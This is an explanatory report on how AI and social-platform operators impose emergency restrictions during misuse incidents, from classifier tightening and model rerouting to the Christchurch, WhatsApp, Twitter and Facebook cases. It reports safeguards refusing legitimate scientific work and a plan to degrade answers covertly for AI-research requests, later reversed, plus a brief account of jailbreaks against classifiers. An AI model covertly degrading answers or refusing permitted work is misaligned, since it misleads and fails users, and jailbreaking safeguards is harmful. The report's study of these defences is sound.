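# Emergency interventions by AI and platform operators during fast-moving misuse incidents

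## What is an emergency intervention, and what can an operator switch off?

An emergency intervention is a restriction that a company places on its own online service when people are using the service to cause harm and the company cannot wait to learn exactly what is happening. The company might limit how many times a user can forward a message, or take an AI model offline. It acts outside its normal schedule for product changes and intends to review the restriction later. Social platforms did this repeatedly between 2018 and 2021. AI companies have since done the same, including in June 2026, with the worldwide withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time).

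In this report, the operator is the company that runs a platform or serves an AI model and can change it centrally. A misuse incident is a period in which people use the service to cause harm and the operator must respond before it fully understands what is happening. A lever is a single control the operator can change, such as a sharing limit, a feature or access to a model.

Most restrictions that operators impose are not emergency interventions. An emergency intervention often leaves the underlying fault in place and makes it harder to reach, which also affects people who were doing nothing wrong. A security patch, by contrast, repairs a fault in the software and is meant to be permanent. Routine moderation applies standing rules to individual posts or accounts. A planned product change may also remove a feature, but on the company's own timetable and after testing.

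In practice the categories are hard to separate, because a company in trouble will often patch, restrict and rewrite its policy in the same week. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classify each action by what triggered it. If a regulator's order leads a company to stop offering its model for a risky use in one country, and the company also updates its acceptable-use policy, they class the pause as a reactive restriction and the new policy as ordinary access management. Under their rules, a promise not to use AI for some task counts as a system restriction only if the company also changes the system.

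Lifting an emergency restriction means ending it, either all at once or in stages. This differs from a version rollback, in which the operator returns a product to an earlier version, and which can itself be the emergency measure.

### Control from the operator's side

When someone uses a chatbot, their device normally sends text to the operator's servers, where the model runs and returns a reply. Each request passes through a login check, a request counter, one or more filters and a router that picks the model. The operator controls all of these, so a change to any of them can take effect with the next request. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to incidents with frontier models, limits its proposals to models served this way, because most such restrictions cannot be enforced once anyone can download the model.

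Features in apps are a little harder to switch off because part of the software is on the user's phone. Developers get around this with a remote switch, usually called a feature flag. For example, the app shows a button only if a setting on the operator's server is on, and it checks that setting at launch or periodically. When the operator turns the setting off, the button disappears the next time the app checks, without a software update. The server can also refuse requests sent by the button, which covers phones that have not checked yet. The operator can use the switch only if someone built it beforehand.

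An ordinary fault shows how quickly these controls can work. On 20 July 2026, GitHub (2026) posted a notice at 16:03 UTC that some of the AI models in Copilot, its coding assistant, were performing badly. By 16:39 it had traced errors in one model to an outside provider, and its systems were automatically rerouting traffic. The problem continued, and at 17:21 GitHub was still advising users to pick another model.

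### The levers, from narrow to broad

The table applies only if the operator already has the switch it needs. Throttling limits how often or how widely people can do something without forbidding it. Down-ranking lowers content's place in a feed or in search so that fewer people see it. Geoblocking disables a function for users in certain countries.

| Lever | What it stops | Harmless users affected | Speed | Undoing it |
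|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banning an account | Further use by a known abuser, until they open another account | People whom the operator misidentifies or who share the account | Immediate, once the operator knows the account | Easy |
| Limiting rates (throttling) | Volume, such as mass messaging or automated queries | Heavy users and businesses with automated workflows | Immediate | Easy: one number |
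| Restricting sharing | Spread from person to person or group to group | People passing on news or warnings | Fast | Easy |
| Down-ranking | Reach, though the content stays up | Authors of posts that resemble the target | Fast for known posts, slower if the operator must first build a way to find them | Easy, but the lost audience does not come back |
| Disabling a feature | All misuse that depends on the feature | Everyone who used it properly | Immediate | Easy |
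| Tightening a safety classifier | Requests that resemble the known misuse | People whose legitimate work looks similar | Fast for a changed threshold, slower for a retrained classifier | Easy |
| Sending requests to a weaker model | The extra help that only the stronger model can give | The same people, who get a worse answer instead of none | Immediate | Easy |
| Geoblocking | Use from one country, except by people who disguise their location | Everyone else in that country | Immediate | Easy, unless a legal order stands in the way |
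| Withdrawing a model | All use of that model | Every user, and every product built on it | Immediate | Technically simple, but customers may have left |

The order is only rough. A rate limit on all users, for example, affects far more people than a geoblock in a small country. Nearly everything in the last column is technically easy, but an operator may still not feel able to do it.

An account ban is only as precise as the operator's knowledge of who is behind a request. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes how this affects developers whose products send requests to the company's models. When suspicious activity crosses a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access. If the developer labels each end user with an identifier, OpenAI can cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access, so one abuser can take down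 the product for everyone else who uses it. The restriction period is seven days, and a customer who thinks the restriction is a mistake can ask support to end it sooner. OpenAI concedes that it will sometimes flag legitimate security research. This is hard to avoid with dual-use work, which can help both attackers and defenders.

Rerouting requests to a weaker model is a newer idea and in some ways a gentler one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how a request to Fable 5 that trips the biology filter goes to Opus 5, a capable model with less biological skill, so a student with an innocent question still gets an answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar arrangement for Opus 5, in which users can turn off automatic switching. If they do, the conversation pauses when a message is flagged, and they can reword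 the message or send it to a less capable model themselves. OpenAI likewise lets some users whose requests need additional safety checks retry with a faster model that may handle complex work less well.

Users can allow for a weaker answer only if they know they are getting one. Anthropic at first planned to make Fable 5 less effective, without telling users, when it detected requests aimed at developing frontier language models. After an outcry, the company apologised and made the restriction visible, with flagged requests falling back openly to an older model, Opus 4.8. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. The restriction was a standing safeguard, but the objection to hiding it applies equally in an emergency,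 because users who do not know that the operator has degraded their results cannot appeal and may act on a bad answer.

Operators tend to use geoblocking when pressure comes from a particular country. In 2023, after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done. As Popchanovska and colleagues recount, OpenAI disabled ChatGPT in Italy and resumed the service that spring, after remedying several of the violations. The trigger was a privacy failure rather than misuse, but operators can use geoblocking in response to either.

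### Safety classifiers and false positives

A safety classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests or outputs and blocks those it scores as harmful. It adds a second defence to the main model, which developers also train to refuse harmful requests. People still find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour at once.

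Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives figures for two generations of such a system. The company wrote rules about what to allow (such as help with college chemistry homework) and what to block (such as help making the most tightly controlled chemicals). It then generated artificial examples from the rules and trained the classifiers on them. The first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it also raised computing costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. These refusals are false positives, meaning harmless requests, posts or users that a safeguard blocks by mistake.

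The second generation works in two stages. First, a probe that takes very little compute screens all traffic by reading the numbers that the main model computes internally as it processes a conversation. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a classifier that takes more compute and reads the request and the reply together. The probe can flag exchanges readily because a flag at this stage has no effect on the user. It flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*. Over a month of real traffic, the full system refused 0.05% of harmless queries and used roughly 1% more compute.

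Whether 0.05% is small depends on how rare the harmful requests are. Suppose that a service receives a million requests a day and that its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones. On an ordinary day 100 requests are harmful; during a misuse incident, 10,000 are. (These volumes are invented, and the error rates are Anthropic's.)

| | Harmful requests | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked at 0.38% | Harmless requests blocked at 0.05% |
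|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 100 | 95 | about 3,800 | about 500 |
| Misuse incident | 10,000 | 9,500 | about 3,760 | about 495 |

On the ordinary day, the older classifier blocks 40 harmless requests for every harmful one it catches, and the newer one blocks about five. During the incident, most blocks are correct with either classifier. The number of harmless users affected is almost the same, but the blocking prevents more harm. A setting that makes sense at the height of an attack can therefore prevent too little harm a week later to justify the inconvenience to harmless users.

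An operator can tighten a classifier by lowering the score at which it blocks or by training it to catch a particular technique, but tightening raises the rate of false alarms. Anthropic trained a classifier to catch a technique that Amazon had reported. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the classifier blocked more than 99% of attempts but raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

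Averages also hide where false positives occur. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Vals AI counted Fable 5's refusals as failures, instead of letting Opus 4.8 answer those questions, the overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The safeguards were barely noticeable for most people, but a scientist could have found the model unusable for much of the day.

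### Five types of correction

O'Brien and colleagues sort the restrictions available to an AI developer into five groups:

1. Restrictions on users: blocking particular people or groups, or keeping a list of approved ones.
2. Limits on access frequency: caps on prompts, on the model's calls to outside software, on the number of users, or on the number of applications built on the model.
3. Restrictions on capabilities or features: filtering outputs, shortening the amount of text the model can take into account, removing customers' ability to retrain it, or limiting how far it can act on its own.
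4. Restrictions on use cases: prohibiting high-stakes applications, offering only a narrower version of the model, or cutting its access to tools such as web browsing.
5. Shutdown: taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, destroying it, or barring its return until independent reviewers approve.

The groups are meant to be combined. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, criminals and political operatives misuse software agents built on a company's model, and the company brings back an hourly cap on prompts for everyone except approved safety-critical customers such as emergency services. It lifts the cap several months later. The approved list makes such a broad measure bearable, but it can also be a weak point. In a second scenario, another company considers exempting its approved customers but realises that attackers could break into those accounts,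 so it withdraws the model from everyone.

Some restrictions can trigger automatically, which suits failures that move faster than people can meet, while others need someone to deliberate. (The same paper sets out a full response process, from preparation to recovery.)

The paper treats shutdown separately because it can break other companies' products and, in some industries, lead to deaths. It describes two early withdrawals as easy by comparison. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours over toxic output, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days over fabricated content. Almost nothing depended on either of them yet. The concern that companies will hesitate far longer once thousands of other services depend on a model seems reasonable.

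Two omissions reflect the typology's age and focus. It omits down-ranking, which makes little sense for a chatbot without a feed. It also omits Anthropic's current practice of switching individual requests to a weaker model, although it does advise developers to prepare fallback systems for customers who lose service.

### How often companies restrict their AI systems

Popchanovska and colleagues offer the broadest count of responses to AI incidents. They took 9,705 entries, each represented by one news article, from three public databases: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. A language model, GPT-5-mini, searched each article for actions taken in response. It found none in 2,803 entries, some of which did not describe an incident, and a formatting error removed nine more. The model then gave each of the remaining 6,893 entries up to five labels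 from a list of 32 types of response.

Restrictions on an AI system appear in 19.5% to 25.2% of the classified entries, depending on the database. This category includes both limits on the system or its features and limits on where and how people may use it, so the share for system and feature restrictions alone can be no higher. The combined category makes up between 14% and 18% of all 9,705 entries. Legal and regulatory action is more common, at 33.5% to 44.6% of classified entries, and so are investigations, at 30.1% to 42.8%. News coverage probably accounts for part of the gap, since reporters are more likely to cover a lawsuit than a quietly lowered rate limit.

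The labels are fairly reliable. Two people independently labelled a sample of 300 entries, and the model agreed with each of them more closely than they agreed with each other. But all three worked from the category names without the definitions, and some labels are clearly wrong. One entry about ChatGPT defaming a Norwegian man is labelled a restriction because the article also mentioned that Apple had suspended an unrelated news-summary tool.

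The bigger problem here is that the category is much broader than emergency intervention. It includes OpenAI's decision to have ChatGPT remind users to take breaks, and it covers failures of every kind, not only misuse. A quarter is best read as a generous upper limit on the share of reported responses that include an emergency restriction. The data also come from press reports, including reports of announcements that companies may never have carried out, and the study did not test whether any response reduced harm.

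## How have social platforms slowed abuse that was spreading by the hour?

A count of news reports doesn't measure how fast an operator acted or how much abuse got through in the meantime. The public record is fuller for three incidents on social platforms: the spread of a terrorist's video on Facebook and YouTube in 2019, the rumours on WhatsApp that led to lynchings in India in 2018, and the takeover of famous Twitter accounts in 2020.

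### Christchurch, March 2019

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook Live. Facebook's deputy general counsel wrote in *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) that the video had fewer than 200 views while it was live, and that the first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, by which time it had about 4,000 views. But a user of the message board 8chan had already posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

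From then on, Facebook worked to remove copies. It made a hash of the original (a short identifier computed from the file), and its systems automatically removed videos that looked similar. Screen recordings were harder to detect, so Facebook began to match the sound as well. In the first 24 hours it removed about 1.5 million copies, an average of 17 a second, and blocked more than 1.2 million of those at upload. The other 300,000 or so, as Digital Trends noted, got onto the site before Facebook removed them. People could therefore still find many copies of the massacre, even though blocking four uploads in five would be respectable for most kinds of content. Sonderby gave no view count for these copies, but the total was probably far above 4,000.

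YouTube was receiving new copies of the Christchurch attack video as often as once a second, according to a company statement in 1News' *YouTube saw 'tens of thousands' of Christchurch attack videos uploaded* (2019). Tubefilter (2019) reported that YouTube first classed "New Zealand", "Christchurch" and related terms as newsworthy, so that searches mainly returned videos from trusted sources. This step was fairly routine by then and wasn't enough, so YouTube next removed the option to sort search results by upload date. Many of the newest videos showed the attack, and sorting by date had made it easy to find copies that moderators had not reached yet. Removing the option didn't delete any videos, but it gave moderators more time to find them.

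YouTube's most drastic step was to suspend human review of the videos its software flagged. Normally a person checked each flagged video before it came down, but during the suspension flagged videos came down at once. In a Washington Post interview that The Independent carried, YouTube executive Neal Mohan described a team that had worked through the night and was still losing ground, partly because people had altered many of the clips enough to get past the detection software.

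Removing videos without a human check was bound to catch some harmless ones, presumably including news reports, and YouTube told uploaders to appeal if they thought a removal was a mistake. The choice seems defensible for the same reason as a strict classifier at the height of an attack, but less so as uploads slow down. Digital Trends reported that three days later YouTube still had not restored the human check or some search functions. YouTube said it had removed tens of thousands of videos and closed hundreds of accounts, but it gave no exact count of uploads, so outsiders cannot calculate what share it caught.

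The companies had to make these decisions before any official had ruled on the video. New Zealand's Classification Office announced a ban on 20 March, five days after the attack. By then, Facebook had designated the shootings as terror attacks under its own rules so that it could also remove praise and support for them.

YouTube described its search and review changes as temporary. Facebook made a more lasting change that May, adopting a "one strike" policy that tightened the rules on who may use Facebook Live. *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a review by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, lists the policy among several restrictions that Facebook placed on live video after Christchurch.

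### The Content Incident Protocol

A hash that Facebook makes is useful to YouTube only if the two companies can exchange it. They already had a way to do so. In 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which runs a shared database of hashes, and after Christchurch Facebook contributed more than 800 visually distinct videos to it. GIFCT's members then wrote a procedure for declaring an emergency together, the Content Incident Protocol. According to GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol*, four conditions must hold:

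1. A terrorist, violent extremist or mass violence event has taken place in the real world.
2. The perpetrator or an accomplice has streamed or recorded video of it.
3. The video shows murder or attempted murder.
4. The video is circulating on members' platforms, or so widely elsewhere that it will inevitably reach them.

GIFCT's Operating Board, which in 2022 consisted of the four founding companies, formally decides whether to activate the protocol. Members can then add hashes of the attacker's material to the database. Each company searches its own service for matches and applies its own rules to what it finds, so an activation does not require anyone to delete anything. The activation ends when members confirm that the volume of material and its potential impact have noticeably decreased, though there is no numerical threshold for this, and a debrief follows. GIFCT rehearsed the protocol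 at Europol in September 2019 and in Wellington that December. Between the two rehearsals, it used the protocol after a shooting in Halle, Germany.

On 14 May 2022, a gunman who had modelled himself on the Christchurch attacker shot thirteen people, most of them Black, at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, killing ten. He streamed the attack on the live video service Twitch, which cut him off within two minutes of the start of the violence. At most 28 people had watched any of the stream. GIFCT activated the protocol at 4:52 pm, about two hours after the attack. It closed the protocol at 6:31 pm the next day, citing the time that had passed and members' reports on how many new versions people were still trying to upload (GIFCT, 2022). Members had added about 740 distinct images and 130 distinct videos.

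This response was much faster than the one in 2019, but millions of people still saw the footage. Somebody, probably a viewer, had recorded the stream. Users then posted links on the large platforms to copies on smaller sites, most of which did not belong to GIFCT and could not use its database. Facebook told Ofcom that most of what spread on its services was these links, and a hash of a video cannot match a link to it. GIFCT had announced the year before that it would add hashes for links and for attackers' manifestos in PDF form, but its *Incident Response* (2022) acknowledges that neither was ready when the attack came. By 19 May, the UN-backed group Tech Against Terrorism had found 105 unique copies of the video and manifesto on 26 platforms.

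Ofcom wrote that industry responses "appear to have played very little role in determining spread". It based this on a comparison of the Buffalo attack with one in Memphis, where a gunman streamed part of a series of shootings on Facebook Live in September 2022. GIFCT activated the protocol for both attacks, and closed it after 18 hours in the Memphis case (GIFCT, 2022), but the Memphis footage spread far less. Ofcom attributed the difference to ideology, since a small, dedicated group had promoted the Buffalo video, while the Memphis gunman does not seem to have had a cause.

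That is a good reason to think that demand for a video matters a great deal. It is only weak evidence against the protocol, because GIFCT responded in much the same way both times, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened if it had done nothing. Some of the experts Ofcom interviewed thought that the protocol and the database had significantly reduced the amount of terrorist footage on members' platforms, though the footage could still have spread widely elsewhere. The database can also spread mistakes. If one company adds a harmless video by mistake, every member that relies on the database may repeat the error.

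In 2025, GIFCT replaced the protocol with three types of activation, which it describes in *The Incident Response Framework*. The closest to the old protocol is the Perpetrator Content Incident, which covers any material an attacker produced in connection with an attack. A Digital Footprint Incident covers attackers who had a significant online presence but made no such material, and an Incident Advisory covers events where the facts are still very unclear.

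GIFCT now declares emergencies much more often. It activated the old protocol nine times between the Halle attack in October 2019 and an attack in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists seven Perpetrator Content Incidents between January and September 2026, and GIFCT announced three more in October, in South Africa, Romania and Malaysia. Some of the increase must come from the looser criteria, since the old protocol required video of a murder or attempted murder.

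Two activations from 2026 can be set beside Buffalo. In May two teenagers shot dead three men at a San Diego mosque and left writings that named the Christchurch attack as a primary inspiration, according to ISD (2026), a research group that studies extremism. GIFCT (2026) and, for an attack in Montreal the following month, GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026) published these figures:

| Attack | Activation | Time until closure | Distinct items added |
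|---|---|---|---|
| Buffalo, May 2022 | About 2 hours after the attack | 26 hours | About 870 |
| San Diego, May 2026 | The next day | 46 hours | About 110 |
| Montreal, June 2026 | The next day | 34 hours | About 6 |

The later start in 2026 need not mean a slower response, because GIFCT can activate only once an attacker's material is circulating. The last column counts visually different versions, so it mostly reflects how hard people worked to get altered copies past the filters. GIFCT cautions that the count does not show how many people saw the material. Members can keep adding hashes after an activation closes, so routine blocking continues after the heightened coordination ends.

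UK regulators are beginning to expect such protocols. In June 2026, Ofcom announced that it was adding crisis response to its safety codes, including a temporary team during each crisis and a written analysis afterwards that Ofcom can demand to see.

### WhatsApp, 2018–2020

Facebook and YouTube could inspect what people uploaded, but WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender's and recipient's phones can decrypt them. The company's servers relay scrambled data and cannot compare the contents with a database of hashes.

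In 2018, messages circulating on WhatsApp in India falsely accused people of belonging to gangs that abducted children. Mobs killed at least 20 people, according to Inquirer's *India asks WhatsApp to prevent misuse after mob killings*, or 23 by the count in BOOM's *Government's Stern Warning Forces WhatsApp To Say, "Will Step Up Efforts"* (2018). The government told Parliament that its technology ministry had sent WhatsApp a notice on 3 July. The ministry wrote again after a mob killed a software engineer in Bidar. BOOM's *Government's second warning to WhatsApp threatens legal action* reports that the ministry said companies that remained "mute spectators" could face legal action as abettors.

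On 19 July, 16 days after the first notice, WhatsApp announced a test that would limit forwarding to 20 chats, or five in India, where it would also remove the quick-forward button beside photos and videos. Users had been able to forward a message to more than 250 recipients at once, according to the Recode report excerpted in MediaWell's *WhatsApp Will Drastically Limit Forwarding to Stop the Spread of Fake news*. India was WhatsApp's largest market, with 200 million of its 1.5 billion users (Fortune, 2018). In its announcement, *More changes to forwarding* (2018), WhatsApp presented the limit as a way to keep the app feeling private and did not mention the killings.

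The app on the sender's phone can enforce a limit like this without anyone reading the messages, because it only has to count the chats the user picks when forwarding. Later limits also depend on how many times a message has already been forwarded. WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp* explains that each message carries a hidden counter that goes up by one with every forward. The counter does not record who wrote the message or who forwarded it.

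Whether a rumour grows or dies out depends on how many new readers each reader brings in. Suppose that one reader in 100 forwards the rumour to as many chats as the app allows, and that each chat contains ten people who have not seen it (both figures are invented). With a limit of 250 chats, each reader brings in 25 more on average. With a limit of 20, each brings in two, so the number of new readers still doubles at each step. With a limit of five, the average falls to one half, and the rumour dies out.

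Real forwarding is more complicated than the example. WhatsApp reported that total forwards fell by only about 25% when the limits came in, probably because few people had ever sent anything to 250 chats. The limit also applies to each act of forwarding, so a determined user can forward the same message again. And some chats are large groups. If each chat in the example held 100 new readers instead of ten, every reader would lead to five more even under the five-chat limit. A modelling study, *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), likewise found that such limits can delay a message considerably but cannot stop a highly viral one from spreading through public groups. The delay is still useful when the danger is immediate, such as a mob gathering that night.

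WhatsApp never went back to the old limit. It tightened the rules in steps:

| Date | Limit on forwarding |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | 20 chats at once; five in India |
| January 2019 | Five chats at once, worldwide |
| April 2020 | One chat at a time for messages that people have already forwarded at least five times |
| May 2022 | One group at a time for any message that someone has already forwarded |

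The January 2019 change applied only to people with the latest version of the app, because the rule was enforced on the phone. The April 2020 change was a response to the pandemic. WhatsApp had seen a significant increase in forwarding, which users said could feel overwhelming and could help spread misinformation. The company acknowledged that people were also forwarding useful information, jokes and prayers, but it had no way to exempt those messages.

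By 2024 WhatsApp regarded its forwarding limits as part of the product's design and was unwilling to use them as an emergency measure again. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on internet policy, asked it to add a temporary pause before forwarding during elections. Mozilla's *WhatsApp responds to our elections questions* reports that the company refused. WhatsApp said that more friction would increase the number of harmless messages affected, and that a limit in one country would miss voters and senders abroad. It also said that changing the app for only some users would be hard, both technically and as a matter of policy. Mozilla replied that such a large company could surely manage. WhatsApp's history supports Mozilla on the technical point, because the company set a tighter limit for India alone in 2018, but the objection about people abroad is harder to answer.

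### Twitter, July 2020

On 15 July 2020 attackers phoned employees of Twitter (now X) and tricked some of them into giving up their login details. Some of these employees could not manage accounts themselves, but their logins let the attackers study the company's internal processes and work out whom to target next, according to Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020). The attackers eventually reached the support tools and used them to target 130 accounts. They reset the passwords of 45 of these accounts, logged in and tweeted from them.

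The attackers' targets included the accounts of Joe Biden, Barack Obama and Elon Musk. The tweets asked people to send bitcoin and promised a larger sum in return. According to SecurityWeek's coverage of a later investigation report by New York's Department of Financial Services, the attackers took about $118,000 in bitcoin and put the scam in front of millions of people within a couple of hours.

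Twitter restricted a whole class of accounts because locking only those that had posted the scam would have let the attackers move on to others, and it did not know which would be next. Fortune's *Twitter hackers didn't access user passwords* (2020) reported that it temporarily blocked tweets from verified accounts, which had a blue badge showing that Twitter had confirmed who owned them. Twitter also prevented many users from changing their passwords, locked accounts whose passwords had changed recently, and cut off access to its internal systems. Twitter's description of the incident gives no exact times, but the restrictions began shortly after the company noticed the attack, and many accounts could tweet again late the same day. By 17 July Twitter had restored most of the accounts it had locked over password changes.

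The freeze could not undo the attackers' earlier access to private data. They had already opened the private messages of 36 accounts, including those of an elected official in the Netherlands, and downloaded the stored data of seven accounts.

The lockdown also silenced people the public needed to hear from. That evening a line of storms was crossing the American Midwest. National Weather Service accounts across Missouri and Illinois went silent while forecasters were issuing tornado warnings, HSToday reported. The office in Lincoln, Illinois, could not tweet about an approaching tornado, according to The Daily Beast's *Twitter lockdown blocked Illinois National Weather Service from sending vital updates*. The weather offices had verified accounts because people believe them, which is also why the attackers wanted such accounts.

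Twitter might have spared the weather offices with the approved list that O'Brien and colleagues suggest, which would exempt emergency services from a general restriction. Their warning about such lists also applies, since an attacker in control of a weather account could have posted a false alarm during a real storm. In hindsight, Twitter could have blocked password resets and let accounts whose passwords had not changed recently keep tweeting. The attackers got into accounts by resetting passwords, so those accounts were probably still in their owners' hands. But this would have required knowing how the attackers were getting in, which Twitter may not have known in the first hour.

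Twitter's restrictions on its own staff lasted much longer than those on its users. On 30 July, more than two weeks after the attack, the company was still severely limiting employees' access to internal tools while it made permanent changes to them. Users had trouble downloading their data. Twitter also warned that it would be slower to respond to account support requests and reports of abusive tweets.

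## What did Facebook's emergency measures of 2020 and 2021 involve?

Unlike Twitter, which had to improvise its freeze of July 2020, Facebook had a known date to prepare for, the US presidential election on 3 November 2020. Its staff drew up a list of temporary changes in advance, which they called "break the glass" measures. Facebook switched them on around the vote and later lifted more than half. It hurried to bring some back on 6 January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress from certifying his defeat.

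Outsiders know an unusual amount about these decisions. Frances Haugen, a former product manager on Facebook's election team, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to US regulators, and her lawyers passed redacted copies to Congress. The House committee that investigated the attack obtained more, including a log of when Facebook switched each measure on and off. Committee staff summarised the evidence in a 122-page draft, *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol*. Committee members circulated the draft but did not release it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What the Jan. 6 probe found out about social media* (2023), so its judgements are those of the staff.

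### The list

Facebook's Civic Integrity team, led by Samidh Chakrabarti, prepared 63 measures. Many left posts online but changed how far or fast the posts spread. Chakrabarti reported to Guy Rosen, the vice-president in charge of the company's work against abuse.

One employee thought the most effective measure against hate speech was to down-rank posts according to how likely they were to break the rules. Software estimated that likelihood and lowered each post's ranking by the same percentage, so a post with a 10% chance of being hate speech would rank 10% lower.

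This was useful because the software was bad at finding hate speech. Facebook let it act on posts automatically only at a setting where it was right 95% of the time, and at that setting, the employee wrote, it caught about 1% of the hate speech on the site. At a setting loose enough to catch even 10%, fewer than one in four flagged posts would have been hateful. Suppose users write 10,000 hateful posts (an invented number). The strict setting would catch about 100 of them plus five harmless posts, while the loose setting would catch 1,000 plus more than 3,000 harmless ones. Deleting 3,000 harmless posts would be hard to defend, but showing them slightly lower in people's feeds does much less damage.

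Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, considered this measure in April 2020. He first limited its strength because he worried it would reduce "meaningful social interactions", the company's main metric for how much people engage with posts. He eventually allowed it at full strength, but only in an emergency.

Groups were a harder problem because they could grow very large before Facebook's software had the two or three weeks of posts it needed to classify them. Facebook therefore stopped recommending any group less than 21 days old, and then any US group that it classed as political. Good evidence supported the second step. Among political groups in its recommendations, 14.6% of views were of groups that Facebook later removed for breaking the rules, compared with 0.8% among other groups. But Facebook failed to stop recommending political groups in the months before the vote, according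 to an internal write-up catalogued by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About Donald Trump, the 2020 Election*.

Facebook also limited each person to 100 group invitations a day. The previous limit may have been as high as 2,250, but the committee received inconsistent figures. Executives had resisted such limits before. According to a colleague's email, Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, refused to impose a cap when 500 users sent 70,000 invitations to join groups that spread vaccine misinformation.

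The table shows when Facebook used some of the main measures, according to the committee staff's draft.

| Measure | Switched on | Lifted | After 6 January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop recommending groups under 21 days old | 4 October | Never | Became permanent |
| Slow the spread of links to unfamiliar websites | 9 October | 10 December | No recorded return |
| Limit group invitations to 100 per person per day | Mid-October | 16 December | Returned, then lifted again |
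| Stop recommending political groups | 20 October | Never | Became permanent |
| Freeze comments in groups with a lot of hate speech or incitement | Late October | 1 December | Returned until 29 January |
| Down-rank posts in proportion to the chance that they incite violence | 26 October | 3 December | Returned until 25 January |
| Down-rank people who repeatedly share misinformation | 5 November | 3 December | Returned from 14 to 29 January |
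| Down-rank posts with keywords for claims of voter fraud | 5 November | 30 November | Returned for two other false claims until 30 January |
| Give more weight to reliable news sources | 7 November | 10 December | Returned from 13 January to 16 February |

Some of the other measures were cruder. Facebook limited the reach of live videos that its software flagged as possibly related to the election. *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a Facebook memo to staff, concedes that this also affected unrelated videos. The company also classed the whole United States as a "high risk location", which let it delete harmful posts more aggressively, according to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook*.

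### The change to news ranking

Facebook gave news publishers a secret "news ecosystem quality" score for the quality of their journalism. The score normally had little influence on what people saw. Staff wanted to increase its weight before the election, but in October Zuckerberg delayed the change because he was uneasy about altering people's news sources in the last days of the campaign.

After the vote, staff showed Mark Zuckerberg that false stories about discarded and miscounted ballots were going viral, and he approved the change to News Feed ranking. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that publishers such as CNN, *The New York Times* and NPR became more visible, while partisan pages such as Breitbart on the right and Occupy Democrats on the left became less visible.

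Some employees liked the result and asked at a staff meeting whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen told reporters there had never been a plan to make the changes permanent. John Hegeman, who ran the news feed, said the company would learn from them even if it reversed them. When Facebook reversed them in December, a spokesman again called them temporary and said the company was still showing people authoritative news, Engadget reported.

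Facebook's usual argument for ending the break-glass measures was that they were "blunt instruments". Its memo compared them to closing all of a town's roads because of a threat in one neighbourhood. This is a good argument for ending the limit on live video, but a weaker one for ending the preference for publishers with better journalism. A better reason to end that preference would have been that a secret score is a poor basis for permanently deciding what more than two billion people read.

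Staff wanted to make other measures permanent too. Hegeman wanted to keep slowing the spread of links to unfamiliar websites, and members of the integrity team wanted to keep slowing "deep reshares", which are posts that reach people through a chain of shares from someone they may not know. Facebook declined both. A spokesman, Andy Stone, told Michigan Public that slowing deep reshares affected harmless posts just as strongly as harmful ones, so the company used the measure sparingly.

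### Lifting the measures in December

Violence and incitement on Facebook rose by as much as 45% in the days after the election, by one internal metric. The company's metrics had returned to their earlier levels by the beginning of December, and it set 8 December as the target date for lifting the emergency measures. It phased out several of them in stages, such as the extra weight for reliable news, which it cut to 75%, 50% and then 25% before ending it. Staff debated each emergency measure and extended some that dealt with incitement because they were still worried about comments.

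On 8 December an employee noted that Facebook had lifted three measures too early because of an "execution error". One froze comments in groups with a lot of hateful or violent speech, another automatically turned off comments on violent threads, and the third stopped groups from adopting names that attacked the legitimacy of the election. The company left all three off because it judged that the error was unlikely to be obvious and that reversing it was not "worth the risk".

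Senator Richard Blumenthal had asked Facebook to keep its protections until Georgia's runoff elections on 5 January. The company's leaders discussed the request on 3 December and concluded that the measures were for national events that might overwhelm its normal systems, and that a state election would not do so. In the same week, Rosen announced that the company would split up the Civic Integrity team. The company said this would spread the team's expertise, while Haugen thought it weakened the work at a critical moment. According to the committee staff's draft, the reorganisation had been planned for months.

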